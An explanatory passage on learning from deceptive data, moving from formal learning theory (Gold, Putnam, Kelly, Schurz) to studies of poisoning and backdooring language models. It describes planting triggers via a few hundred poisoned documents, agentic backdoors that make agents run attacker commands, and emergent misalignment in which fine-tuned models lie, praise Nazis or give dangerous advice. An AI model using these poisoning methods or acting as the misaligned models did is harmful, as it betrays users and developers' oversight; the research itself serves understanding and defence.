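Once a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. If every type fails, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, it refuses all further offers. This hurts the receiver too, but the threat deters a sender that can foresee it. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the receiver instead plays to limit the worst possible outcome.

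With the mechanism in place, deceptive senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and pay more. The ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by over 40% in the settings that Alon and colleagues highlight.

The protection depends heavily on how strict the checks are. Strict checks often mistake a random sender for a deceiver, and the receiver loses money by refusing its offers. Against one kind of deceptive sender, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with having no mechanism. No single setting was best against every sender. A deceiver who knows the checks can also work out exactly how much it can take without triggering them.

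Alon and colleagues argue that a deceiver gains nothing unless it eventually departs from the behaviour it is imitating. This holds in the ultimatum game, but not for the seller who delivers late on purpose. Once the buyer pays in advance, that seller delivers on time, exactly as a seller who really disliked payment on delivery would, and the buyer gets the expected payoff of 2 on every order. The seller would pass both checks, so this buyer has to rely on a policy, announced in advance, that makes the pretence unprofitable.

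## Endless data and learners that must settle on the truth

A buyer who orders from the same seller every month never has a complete set of records. Finite-sample bounds describe how accurate the buyer can be after a given number of records. An older branch of learning theory concerns only whether the learner will ever reach the right hypothesis and stay with it, however long that takes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) explains this standard with an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time and wants to know whether all of them are black. If she answers "yes" until she sees a raven of another colour, she will eventually give the right answer and keep giving it, whatever colour the ravens are. She can't tell whether "yes" is her final answer, since the next raven might be white. A learner that eventually settles on the target *identifies it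 in the limit*. An ornithologist who never generalizes beyond the ravens she has seen will not do this if all ravens are black, because she will never give the right answer.

### A presenter who tells only the truth

In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked which collections of languages a learner could identify in the limit from correct sentences alone. He treated a language as a set of sentences, so his argument applies to sets of any kind.

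Suppose a seller numbers batches of cable 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and a buyer wants to know which are safe. The buyer believes that either only finitely many batches are safe or all of them are. Each day the seller must name one safe batch. The seller may repeat batches and choose the order, but must eventually name every safe one.

This seller has less freedom than any deceiver so far, but can still defeat every buyer. The seller names batch 1 every day until the buyer guesses that only batch 1 is safe. If the buyer never guesses this, the seller names batch 1 forever, and the buyer has failed on a complete and truthful list for the set {1}. Once the buyer guesses it, the seller names batch 2 every day until the buyer guesses {1, 2}, then batch 3, and so on. If the buyer makes every one of these guesses, the seller eventually names every batch. All batches are then safe, and the buyer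 has changed their guess infinitely often.

Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, shows that the same proof works for any collection that contains an endless chain of sets, each larger than the last, plus the set that combines them all. The difficulty comes from how the candidates are related, not from how complicated any one of them is. If the buyer had ruled out "all batches are safe", they could succeed by always guessing that only the batches named so far are safe. Adding that one candidate makes the problem unsolvable, however good the buyer's memory or strategy.

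Negative examples help. If the seller must also eventually name every unsafe batch, the buyer can guess that all batches are safe until the first unsafe one is named, and from then on guess that the only safe batches are those named as safe so far. The buyer eventually settles on the right answer, whichever candidate is true.

### A demon that contradicts every prediction

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar strategy in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to write down a general logic of induction. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. A predictor sees a sequence of results, each of two kinds, and states a probability for the next one. Putnam wanted a prediction method that a computer program could carry out and that would eventually detect any pattern a program could generate.

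No predictor that a program can run converges on the right answers for every sequence that a program can generate. Given any such predictor, a demon can run the same program and always produce a result to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less, so the predictor never converges. The demon's sequence still has a pattern, because the demon is following a program, and a different predictor could get every result right.

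For example, suppose a buyer predicts breakages with Laplace's rule of succession. If *k* of the first *n* reels broke, the rule gives the next reel a (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) probability of breaking. The probability starts at 1/2, so the demon may choose either result, and breaks the first reel. The probability rises to 2/3, so the demon makes the second reel hold. That returns the probability to 1/2, and the demon breaks the third reel. The reels alternate between breaking and holding, which is an easy pattern to spot, but the buyer's predictions are never better than a coin toss.

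A predictor can detect every computable pattern if it averages the forecasts of all computable predictors, giving each a positive weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed this in 1964, but no program can compute the average. Solomonoff and Leonid Levin developed a version that a program can approximate ever more closely. According to Sterkenburg, this version doesn't solve the problem, because its user must stop refining the approximation at some point to make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and the demon can defeat it.

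### Which questions a learner can settle

The philosopher Kevin Kelly has used demons to work out which questions a learner can settle in the limit. A hypothesis is *refutable* if, whenever it is false, some finite number of observations will contradict it. "No reel will ever break" is refutable, because one breakage disproves it. Kelly's theorem, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that a learner can identify the right answer in the limit exactly when every possible answer is equivalent to a finite or countable list of refutable hypotheses joined by "or".

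"Only finitely many reels will break" meets this condition. It is true if no reel breaks, or at most one does, or at most two, and so on, and one breakage too many would refute any of these claims. "Infinitely many will break" can't be split into refutable claims like this, so a demon can defeat any buyer who tries to decide between the two answers. The demon sends good reels until the buyer says "finitely many", then sends one that breaks, and repeats the process. If the buyer says "finitely many" infinitely often, infinitely many reels break, so the buyer keeps returning to the wrong answer. If the buyer eventually stops saying it, the demon sends only good reels from then on, so "finitely many" was right.

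The question becomes solvable if the buyer knows that either breakages or holds will eventually stop. The Encyclopedia gives a similar example, in which either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite number of sightings can refute either hypothesis, since any swans of the other color may be the exceptions. But an observer can start with either answer and switch whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far support the other one. Once the exceptions run out, the other color's share grows past 70%, and the observer settles on the right answer. The cable buyer could use the same method, because the assumption excludes every sequence in which breakages and holds both keep recurring, and the demon's strategy depends on those sequences.

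### Is the demon a fair test?

Many people object that nature doesn't study learners in order to mislead them. Suppes (1998), in *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, objects more precisely that Kelly wants a method to succeed in every possible case, while most statisticians are satisfied if it succeeds with probability one. Suppes doubts that any interesting scientific example requires success in every case, and adds that physicists would mostly treat such worries as a joke.

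For example, if a buyer tests reels picked at random from an endless supply, the share that have held so far will approach the true share with probability one. This fails on some sequences, such as one where good and bad reels come in alternating runs, each twice as long as the one before. But when the reels are picked at random, all these sequences together have probability zero.

One reply is that the demon is only a way of describing the proof. Johnson notes that the presenter in Gold's argument doesn't need to know what the learner is thinking, because the proof only has to show that there is a sequence on which the learner fails. A learner can also fail on a sequence that nobody designed to mislead it. For example, a factory with two machines that take turns could easily produce the alternating reels on which Laplace's rule fails.

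Kelly defends the demon differently. In computer science, a proof that no other method could do better than a given one is a good reason to use it. Demon arguments provide such proofs, so they can justify a fallible method of induction by showing that no infallible one exists.

Bayesian learners are typically certain in advance that their beliefs will converge to the truth, but this certainty comes from their own prior beliefs, and the philosopher Gordon Belot has criticised it as overconfidence. Adam Elga replied that a learner can avoid this overconfidence by weakening one of the standard axioms of probability. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that some of the resulting learners have a positive probability of becoming ever more certain of something false.

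Suppes's objection is convincing when the data are drawn at random, but much weaker when a seller chooses them. A seller who knows the buyer's method can send reels in any order, including runs that keep doubling in length, so a guarantee that holds with probability one under random sampling gives the buyer little protection.

### False records in an endless stream

Gold's presenter never lies. Later researchers let the presenter insert some false examples, as long as every true one still appears.

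Even one false example can keep a learner from identifying the truth. Suppose the buyer's candidates are "all batches are safe" and "all batches except 7 are safe". If the second is true and the seller once names batch 7 as safe, the seller's list is the same as an honest list for the first. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a list for one set with finitely many errors is always a perfect list for another set that differs from it in finitely many members. A learner who must allow for such errors therefore can't distinguish candidates that differ in only finitely many members.

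The buyer is harder to mislead when the candidates differ more. If either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered batches are safe, finitely many false examples do no lasting harm, because the buyer can use the same majority rule as the swan observer. Infinitely many false examples can do lasting harm, even if they become extremely rare. Suppose the candidates are "the even batches" and "all batches", and the seller names every batch but leaves longer and longer gaps between the odd ones. This list is honest if all batches are safe. If only the even ones are safe, the odd ones are false examples, and their share of the list falls towards zero. The buyer sees the same list in both cases, so can't tell which candidate is true.

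### Naming one more safe batch

A buyer may not need to know exactly which batches are safe if they can keep finding new safe ones to order. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this easier task, *generation in the limit*, as a simple model of how a language model learns to produce new sentences. After each example, the learner must name an item that has not yet appeared, and it succeeds if, from some point on, every item it names belongs to the target set. Every candidate set must be infinite so that the learner never runs out of new items to name.

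Suppose the buyer knows that all the even batches are safe, and that either the first few odd ones or all of them are safe too. Gold's presenter can still prevent the buyer from ever settling on the exact set. But the buyer can easily generate safe batches by always naming a new even one.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable collection of candidates (one that can be arranged in a numbered list). Mehrotra and colleagues describe a simple method due to Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju. After *n* examples, the learner takes the first *n* candidates on its list and discards any that don't contain every example. It then takes the overlap of the remaining candidates, adding them in list order and stopping just before the overlap would become finite, and names a new member of this overlap.

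The method works because every candidate listed before the target eventually either drops out or turns out to contain the whole target. The overlap of the remaining candidates, up to and including the target, is then the target itself. Because the target is infinite, the learner never stops before reaching it, so everything the learner names belongs to the target.

One false example makes this method fail, because the learner discards the target as soon as it sees an example that isn't in the target. Raman and Raman (2025), in *Generation from Noisy Examples*, proved that other methods can generate from every countable collection despite any finite number of false examples. A learner can eventually avoid the false examples by always looking only at the more recent half of the examples it has seen.

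The false examples can still cause a long delay. *Uniform* generation requires the learner to succeed by a deadline, a fixed number of different examples that is the same for every target and order. Raman and Raman constructed a collection for which this is trivial with honest data but impossible if the deceiver may insert a single false example. If the collection is finite, the learner can meet a deadline, but the deadline has to depend on the number of false examples. Even with two candidates, there may be no deadline that works for every number of false examples.

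Mehrotra and colleagues found that even when false examples never stop, generation remains possible for every countable collection if the false examples' share of the data tends to zero. The deceiver may also omit any number of true examples, provided infinitely many remain. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, had already shown that omissions alone don't prevent generation, since a learner can avoid naming anything false without seeing every true example.

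The learner can't check directly whether the share of false examples tends to zero, because at any moment it has seen only finitely many examples. A wrong candidate may alternate between looking acceptable and unacceptable forever. The method of Mehrotra and colleagues moves a candidate down the list each time it fails a test. The target fails only finitely often, so it eventually stops moving, while the wrong candidates that could do harm keep moving down.

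If the share of false examples doesn't tend to zero, even a small collection can be too hard to generate from. Suppose the buyer knows that the unsafe batches are exactly those whose numbers end in a certain digit, but doesn't know which digit. A seller who may lie slightly more than a tenth of the time can name batches with every final digit equally often. The list then looks the same whichever digit is the bad one, so the buyer can't safely name any batch. With nine or fewer candidate digits, generation would still be possible at this rate.

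A generator may succeed without being of much use. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that a program counts as a successful generator of English even if it only outputs "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on for ever. Researchers have therefore studied *dense* generation, where the learner must cover a positive share of the target, but this is much easier to disrupt. Suppose either all batches are safe or only those numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the seller names the other batches more and more rarely. The buyer can safely name only powers of two, which make up a vanishing share of all batches if every batch is safe. Infinitely many false examples, however rare, can thus rule out dense generation for some collections. Mehrotra and colleagues showed that it becomes possible again when the false share tends to zero and the deceiver can't show late members of the target's standard order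 much too early.

### Advisers who fail when followed

A learner that can't trust its own method might instead follow whichever predictor has the best record. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz calls this kind of strategy *meta-induction*. He pointed out that it is vulnerable to *deceivers*, predictors that are wrong whenever the learner follows them.

Suppose two inspectors paid by the seller predict whether each new reel will hold. They both know the answer, but they always disagree. The buyer follows the inspector with more correct predictions so far, or the first inspector if they are tied.

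| Reel | Whom the buyer follows | First inspector | Second inspector | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first (tied) | wrong | right | wrong |
| 2 | second | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | first (tied) | wrong | right | wrong |
| 4 | second | right | wrong | wrong |

After 100 reels, each inspector has been right 50 times and the buyer has never been right. The buyer could do the opposite of what the leading inspector says, but the inspectors could adapt to that too.

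Schurz's remedy is to combine the predictions in a weighted average. Suppose each predictor *i* states a probability *p*ᵢ(*x*) for each possible result *x*, and starts with a weight *w*(*i*), where the weights add up to 1. The learner's forecast is

*p*(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*(*i*) *p*ᵢ(*x*).

After each result, the learner multiplies every predictor's weight by the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. Define the loss on each result as −log₂ of the probability stated for it. A forecast of 50% then costs 1 bit whatever happens, and a confident mistake costs much more. Sterkenburg shows that, for every sequence of results and every predictor *i*,

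learner's total loss − predictor *i*'s total loss ≤ −log₂ *w*(*i*).

The probability the learner gives the whole sequence is the weighted average of the probabilities the predictors give it, so it is at least *w*(*i*) times the probability predictor *i* gives it. Taking logarithms gives the bound. The proof makes no assumption about how the results or the predictions arise, so the bound also holds against deceivers who know the learner's weights.

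If the two inspectors start with equal weight, the buyer's total loss can therefore never exceed either inspector's by more than 1 bit. Suppose the inspectors disagree about two reels, and each gives a probability of 90% to the result it predicts. On the first reel, the buyer forecasts 50% and loses 1 bit. The second inspector was right, so its weight rises to 0.9. It is then wrong about the second reel. The buyer gave the correct result a probability of 18%, so it loses about 2.47 bits, and the weights return to one half each. Over the two reels, the buyer has lost about 3.47 bits, the same as each inspector.

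Other measures of loss have similar bounds. If the loss is the distance between the forecast and the result, counting "held" as 0 and "broke" as 1, a learner that reduces weights exponentially can keep its average loss over *n* results within

√(ln *m* / (2*n*))

of the best of *m* predictors. With two predictors this is about 0.06 after 100 results and 0.006 after 10,000. The no-regret learners that an opponent can exploit in repeated games use much the same technique. A learner that must answer simply "yes" or "no" can't use these averages directly, and has to choose at random with the corresponding probabilities.

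Schurz uses such results to answer David Hume's problem of how to justify induction without assuming that it works. Nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but a learner can prove in advance that weighted averaging will do nearly as well in the long run as its best available method. Inductive methods have the best record so far, so they currently get more weight in the average.

Critics can object that the guarantee is only relative. The buyer with two dishonest inspectors loses about 174 bits over 100 reels, while someone who always said "50%" would lose only 100. With a third adviser who always says "50%", the buyer would lose at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, more than that adviser, but the buyer has to think of including one. A learner might try to include every computable predictor, but Putnam's argument shows that no program could then compute the average. Even when the forecasts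 of a predictor in the pool converge, a small difference in total loss doesn't ensure that the learner's forecasts do too.

The method also produces forecasts rather than a general hypothesis. The buyer learns how much to trust each inspector about the next reel, but does not learn the load at which the cable breaks.

### Data that look simpler than their source

Learners who prefer simple hypotheses can be deceived in another way. Sterkenburg doubts the common claim that Solomonoff's approach justifies this preference because it gives more probability to sequences that a short program can produce. Solomonoff's predictor succeeds because it gives some weight to every computable possibility, and it can be described without mentioning simplicity.

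Kelly defends the preference without assuming that the truth is simple. Suppose a buyer knows that only finitely many reels will break and wants to know how many. If the buyer always guesses the number of breakages so far, each breakage forces one change of mind. If the buyer guesses "three" before any have broken, the seller can force an extra change by sending good reels until the buyer switches to "none", and then breaking reels one at a time. Starting with the simplest answer therefore minimizes the number of changes in the worst case.

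This doesn't protect the learner from data that only look simple. Suppose every record is true, the first million reels alternate between good and bad, and a long list of coin tosses determines whether each later reel is good. A careful buyer sets aside some of the first million results to test the rule, but "good, bad, good, bad" passes every test because the test data come from the same million. The rule that fits all the reels must include the whole list, and no learner that prefers short rules would choose it.

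Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues (2021), in *A Simplicity Bubble Problem in Formal-Theoretic Learning Systems*, proved that every learning algorithm can be deceived in this way if the data set is large enough. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces them, and assume that simpler data sets are more probable, with each extra bit of program roughly halving the probability. For any learning algorithm, they construct a data set on which the algorithm finds a model that meets its own standard of success but that fresh data will contradict. They make the true best model much more complex than the learner, its data and its model taken together. The learner is then in a "simplicity bubble", which it could leave only with a large amount of fresh data.

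They also proved that such a deceiving data set is at least as probable as any other particular data set above a certain size, up to a constant factor that depends on the learner. This result compares the deceiving data with one alternative at a time, so it doesn't show that deception is likely overall.

The required size is also enormous. Abrahão and colleagues express it with a *Busy Beaver* function, which gives roughly the largest number that a program of a given length can produce before it stops. This function grows faster than any function a program can compute. The best-known version counts the steps of very simple machines. Its value is 47,176,870 for machines with five internal states and too large to write out in digits for machines with six. The theorem therefore has little bearing on data sets of any realistic size, although a seller who knows when the buyer will stop testing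 can use the same trick with a few hundred reels.

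## How poisoned examples are chosen and what they have done to trained models

The theorems about corrupted data show that misleading samples exist, but a deceiver still has to find one that works on a particular learner. If the learner is simple, this may take one line of arithmetic. Researchers have had to train large language models on false examples to find out how the examples affect them.

### Working backwards from the conclusion

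Suppose a buyer has 99 honest measurements with a mean of 10 and relies on the mean of everything in the file. The seller can add one value and wants the buyer to arrive at 12. The 100 values must then add up to 1,200. The honest ones add up to 990, so the false one must be 210. In general, to move the mean of *n* honest values from μ to *t*, the seller adds the single value

(*n* + 1)*t* − *n*μ.

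Few learners allow such a neat solution. Let *E* be the honest sample, *A* the examples that the deceiver adds, *L* the learner and *H* the hypothesis that the deceiver wants it to reach. The deceiver's problem is to

choose *A*, with at most *k* examples, so that *L*(*E* ∪ *A*) is as close as possible to *H*.

This contains a second problem, because the learner usually finds *L*(*E* ∪ *A*) by searching for the hypothesis that best fits the combined data. Each time the deceiver considers different false examples, the result of that search changes, and the deceiver may have to train a copy of the learner to find it. The mean is an easy case because a formula gives the result directly.

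The smallest successful attack is also easy to work out for the cable buyer who counts disagreements. The target and the seller's rule differ only at 0.5 tonnes, so a false record at any other load counts equally for or against both. Only false records at 0.5 tonnes help the seller, and 101 is the fewest that will mislead the buyer.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) gives a more general description, in which the attacker sets a condition for the trained model and looks for a small change to the training data that makes the model meet it. In targeted poisoning, for example, the condition might be that the model gives one chosen case a particular label.

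### Poisoning as teaching

Machine teaching means designing the smallest sample that teaches a learner a given rule. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) describes it as the inverse of machine learning, since the teacher starts from the rule and works out the data. An honest teacher who knows that the cable breaks at 0.5 tonnes or more can teach this to a buyer with an empty file by showing two records, "0.4 tonnes, held" and "0.5 tonnes, broke". With random tests, the buyer would need about 50 to be 99% sure of seeing both loads.

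Poisoning is a form of teaching in which the pupil already has other evidence. A dishonest teacher can be just as brief as an honest one. The records "0.5 tonnes, held" and "0.6 tonnes, broke" would teach the seller's rule to the same buyer. The seller needs 101 false records for the buyer with 1,000 honest ones only because the honest records at 0.5 tonnes contradict that rule.

Mei and Zhu used this connection to design attacks on several standard learners, including logistic regression, and looked for the smallest change to the training data that would achieve the attacker's goal. According to the survey, finding the best teaching set is still an open problem in general, and is especially hard when no formula gives the learner's answer.

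Battista Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). Their method adjusted a false training example step by step, each time in the direction that increased the model's errors. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that a single example raised the error on images of handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. The attacker had to know the learning method and the training data.

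### Two hundred and fifty documents

A large language model has billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so a deceiver can't retrain it to test every candidate set of false examples. Experimenters instead write false documents according to a plan, train models on them and test the resulting models.

Developers train these models in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. Anyone who can publish on the web may therefore be able to influence this data. In *post-training*, developers use a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data to make the model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In many experiments, researchers plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as an unusual phrase.

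Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by pretraining 72 models from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 false documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

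The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model tested, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

| Parameters | Training text, in tokens | Share taken up by 250 false documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
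| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (trained it further on a smaller set of examples), between 50 and 90 false examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

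The models learned little beyond the rule in the false documents. They applied it to new text, but in the language-switching tests, phrases similar to the trigger usually had no effect.

### What happens to the percentages

These results are consistent with the bounds on error, which are stated in percentages. At a corruption rate of 0.00016%, a learner that counts disagreements can keep its error to about 0.00016%, given enough data. But this figure covers only errors on honest cases, where the trigger phrase almost never occurs, so a model that writes gibberish only after that phrase has hardly any error by this measure.

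The cable seller could use the same trick. Suppose the test file also records the colour of each cable's tag, and no genuine record lists a purple one. The seller adds a few false records in which purple-tagged cables hold 0.5 tonnes. If the buyer considers rules that depend on the tag, nothing in the file contradicts a rule that purple-tagged cables are stronger, and another million genuine records on other colours wouldn't either. Once the buyer believes the rule, the seller can deliver weak cable with purple tags. The number of false records needed depends on how many the buyer requires before believing a pattern.

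Larger models may need fewer examples to learn a pattern. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, examines whether larger models are at greater risk, and Souly and colleagues report that larger models were more susceptible.

The corruption rate still matters for a deceiver who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of their text was corrupted, and compared how well they predicted clean text. The damage was roughly

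*C*η^*a*,

where *C* and *a* depended on the model's size and how long it had trained.

If the buyer predicts with the mean, one false value of 210 among 100 values moves the mean by 2 and adds 2², or 4, to the average squared error. If the same value is one among 200, the mean moves by 1 and the squared error rises by 1. Halving the corruption rate cuts the damage to a quarter, so the exponent *a* is 2. Halder and colleagues proved that *a* is normally 2 for any learner whose loss changes smoothly around a single best solution.

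Their language models gave values of *a* that weren't whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest that this is because language contains rare examples that carry a great deal of information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples makes a learner less exposed to false ones but loses some of this information. In a simplified model of this trade-off, *a* depends on a number *q*, which is higher when there are fewer extreme examples. The value of *a* is *q*/(*q* + 2) when the number of examples stays in proportion to the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/*q* when examples are plentiful. If *q* is 4, these values are 2/3 and 3/2. With an exponent of 2/3, a deceiver who uses a thousandth of the false data still does a hundredth of the damage, compared with a millionth if the exponent were 2.

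### What later training removes

A backdoor from pretraining is useful to an attacker only if it survives post-training. Souly and colleagues didn't test this for their 72 models under realistic conditions. In their language-switching experiments, more pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers almost eliminated it in one model, and 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. These examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, so removing it was easier than it would be for a developer who didn't know about the backdoor and couldn't choose examples to oppose it.

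Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used false text to make models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, without a trigger. The text gave reasons ranging from safety to cost. They then tested which company the models were more likely to favour on new questions. Clean models chose the promoted company slightly more than half the time. The table shows how many percentage points this share rose when false text made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

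| Parameters | Increase after pretraining | Increase after clean instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The models had therefore generalised from particular arguments to a preference that they applied to new arguments, but the larger models lost most of this preference in post-training.

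Results at lower rates fit the idea that the amount of false text matters more than its share of the training data. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model at a rate of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% each received between 260,000 and 290,000 false tokens. Before instruction tuning, their preferences had shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, respectively.

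In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite relationship between model size and backdoor survival. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were false. They then used only clean post-training data to turn the models into *agents*, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker had chosen.

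After three stages of post-training, the smallest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of the test prompts containing the trigger. The middle-sized model did so on 51.9% and the largest on 92.7%. Without the trigger, the models almost never ran the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on capability tests.

The trigger in these tests was a family of ordinary-looking strings, and the models learned the general pattern. After the first stage of post-training, the largest model responded to 92.0% of prompts containing strings it had never seen and 92.2% of those containing strings from the false documents. A rare, fixed trigger succeeded only 10.5% of the time in the largest model.

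The two studies' results may differ because post-training reshapes ordinary answers, which a preference between companies can affect, while clean post-training data never include the trigger, so training on them never corrects the response to it. But the studies also used models of different sizes and measured success differently, and even the largest model was small by current standards.

Hu and colleagues also show that 250 documents are not enough for every purpose. In a single run with the rare trigger, the attack succeeded only 1.4% of the time after post-training, even with 2,500 false documents. An attacker probably needs more examples to plant a complicated action that survives post-training than to make a freshly pretrained model write gibberish.

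### Broad conclusions from narrow examples

The false documents in these backdoor experiments stated or demonstrated the behaviour that the attacker wanted. The cable seller instead relies on the buyer to reach a conclusion that no record states. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments in which language models also drew such conclusions.

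In one experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 personal questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. One answer gave Wagner as a favourite composer, which is harmless and true of many people. But if each answer fitted one person in ten, nine independent answers together would fit only one person in a billion.

All 90 questions asked for the answer in the same unusual format. The model took on the persona when new questions asked for that format, but behaved normally and identified itself as ChatGPT when they asked for a different format or none. In a later test by Dubiński and colleagues, models trained this way gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time, and 11% of their answers to other questions were harmful or malicious.

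In the other experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The models then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. One interpretation is that the models inferred from the examples the general character of an assistant who wishes the user harm.

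A comparison supports this interpretation. The same flawed code didn't make the models generally malicious in standard tests when the users in the training examples said they wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The difference must therefore have come from what the requests implied about the assistant's motives.

What a model concludes from its training data also depends on the model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the harm from narrow training varied across test questions, and that they could partly predict it from the model's internal response to each question before that training.

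*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares 104 combinations of models and training sets. The usual eight-question test indicated well how much a model's behaviour had changed overall, but it left about 40% of the variation between types of behaviour unexplained. Two models with the same score could therefore differ considerably in how often they deceived or discriminated.

Experimenters can often predict how far a trained persona will spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that how often a persona appears on other subjects is roughly a straight-line function of how often it appears on the subject of the training examples, when both rates are put on the probit scale. This scale converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. Common ways of restricting the training mostly left the line unchanged,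 so they limited the spread only by making the model learn the persona less strongly on the training subject.

### Conclusions that wait for the right context

If most of the training data are good, a model may learn to behave badly only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no malicious answers to the standard test questions. But when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were malicious. The question had nothing to do with recipes, so the model had generalized from poisonous fish recipes to bad advice about anything connected with the sea.

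Training on flawed code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations had the same effect. The helpful conversations taught GPT-4o to behave well mainly in contexts like their own. Even when 90% of the examples were flawed code, it gave malicious answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary test questions. When the instructions asked it to format its answers like code, the figure was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only a fifth of the examples were flawed.

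Later training reduced the problem but did not quite remove it. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained entirely on flawed code and trained them on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. GPT-4o then almost never gave malicious answers to ordinary questions, but it still did so 0.41% of the time with the code format, compared with 0% for the original model. Most of these malicious answers came from two of the eight questions.

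Developers sometimes try to prevent such lessons with *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to the training examples asking for the odd behaviour, so that the model is less likely to learn to behave that way by default. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with the 90 biographical answers, adding an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When questioned without that instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, even if the question asked for the unusual format, but they nearly always did when the instruction was included. In some models, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back. The models seem to have responded to the wording of the instruction as well as its meaning.

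### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A person who read the 90 biographical answers together might guess whom they described. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the data contain no clue that a reader could recognise. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says that it loves cats.

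Nief and colleagues found that this depends heavily on how the experimenters train the student. Many use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that leaves the original weights *W*₀ unchanged and learns a correction to them:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*.

Here *B* and *A* are two narrow tables of numbers, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank *r* limits its complexity. A preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weak or absent at very low or very high ranks, and it disappeared when the experimenters adjusted all the weights instead.

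The effect also depended on the student seeing the same opening instructions in the test as in training. In one experiment with Alibaba's Qwen model, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with its usual instructions and in 12.9% without them. The original model had mentioned wolves in 8.9%. Most of the effect came from how the student processed the name "Qwen" in the instructions. The student had apparently learned to imitate the teacher's numbers by responding differently to that name, and this also made it mention wolves more often.

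Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. But they couldn't examine how OpenAI's service fine-tunes models, and Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in models trained through that service.

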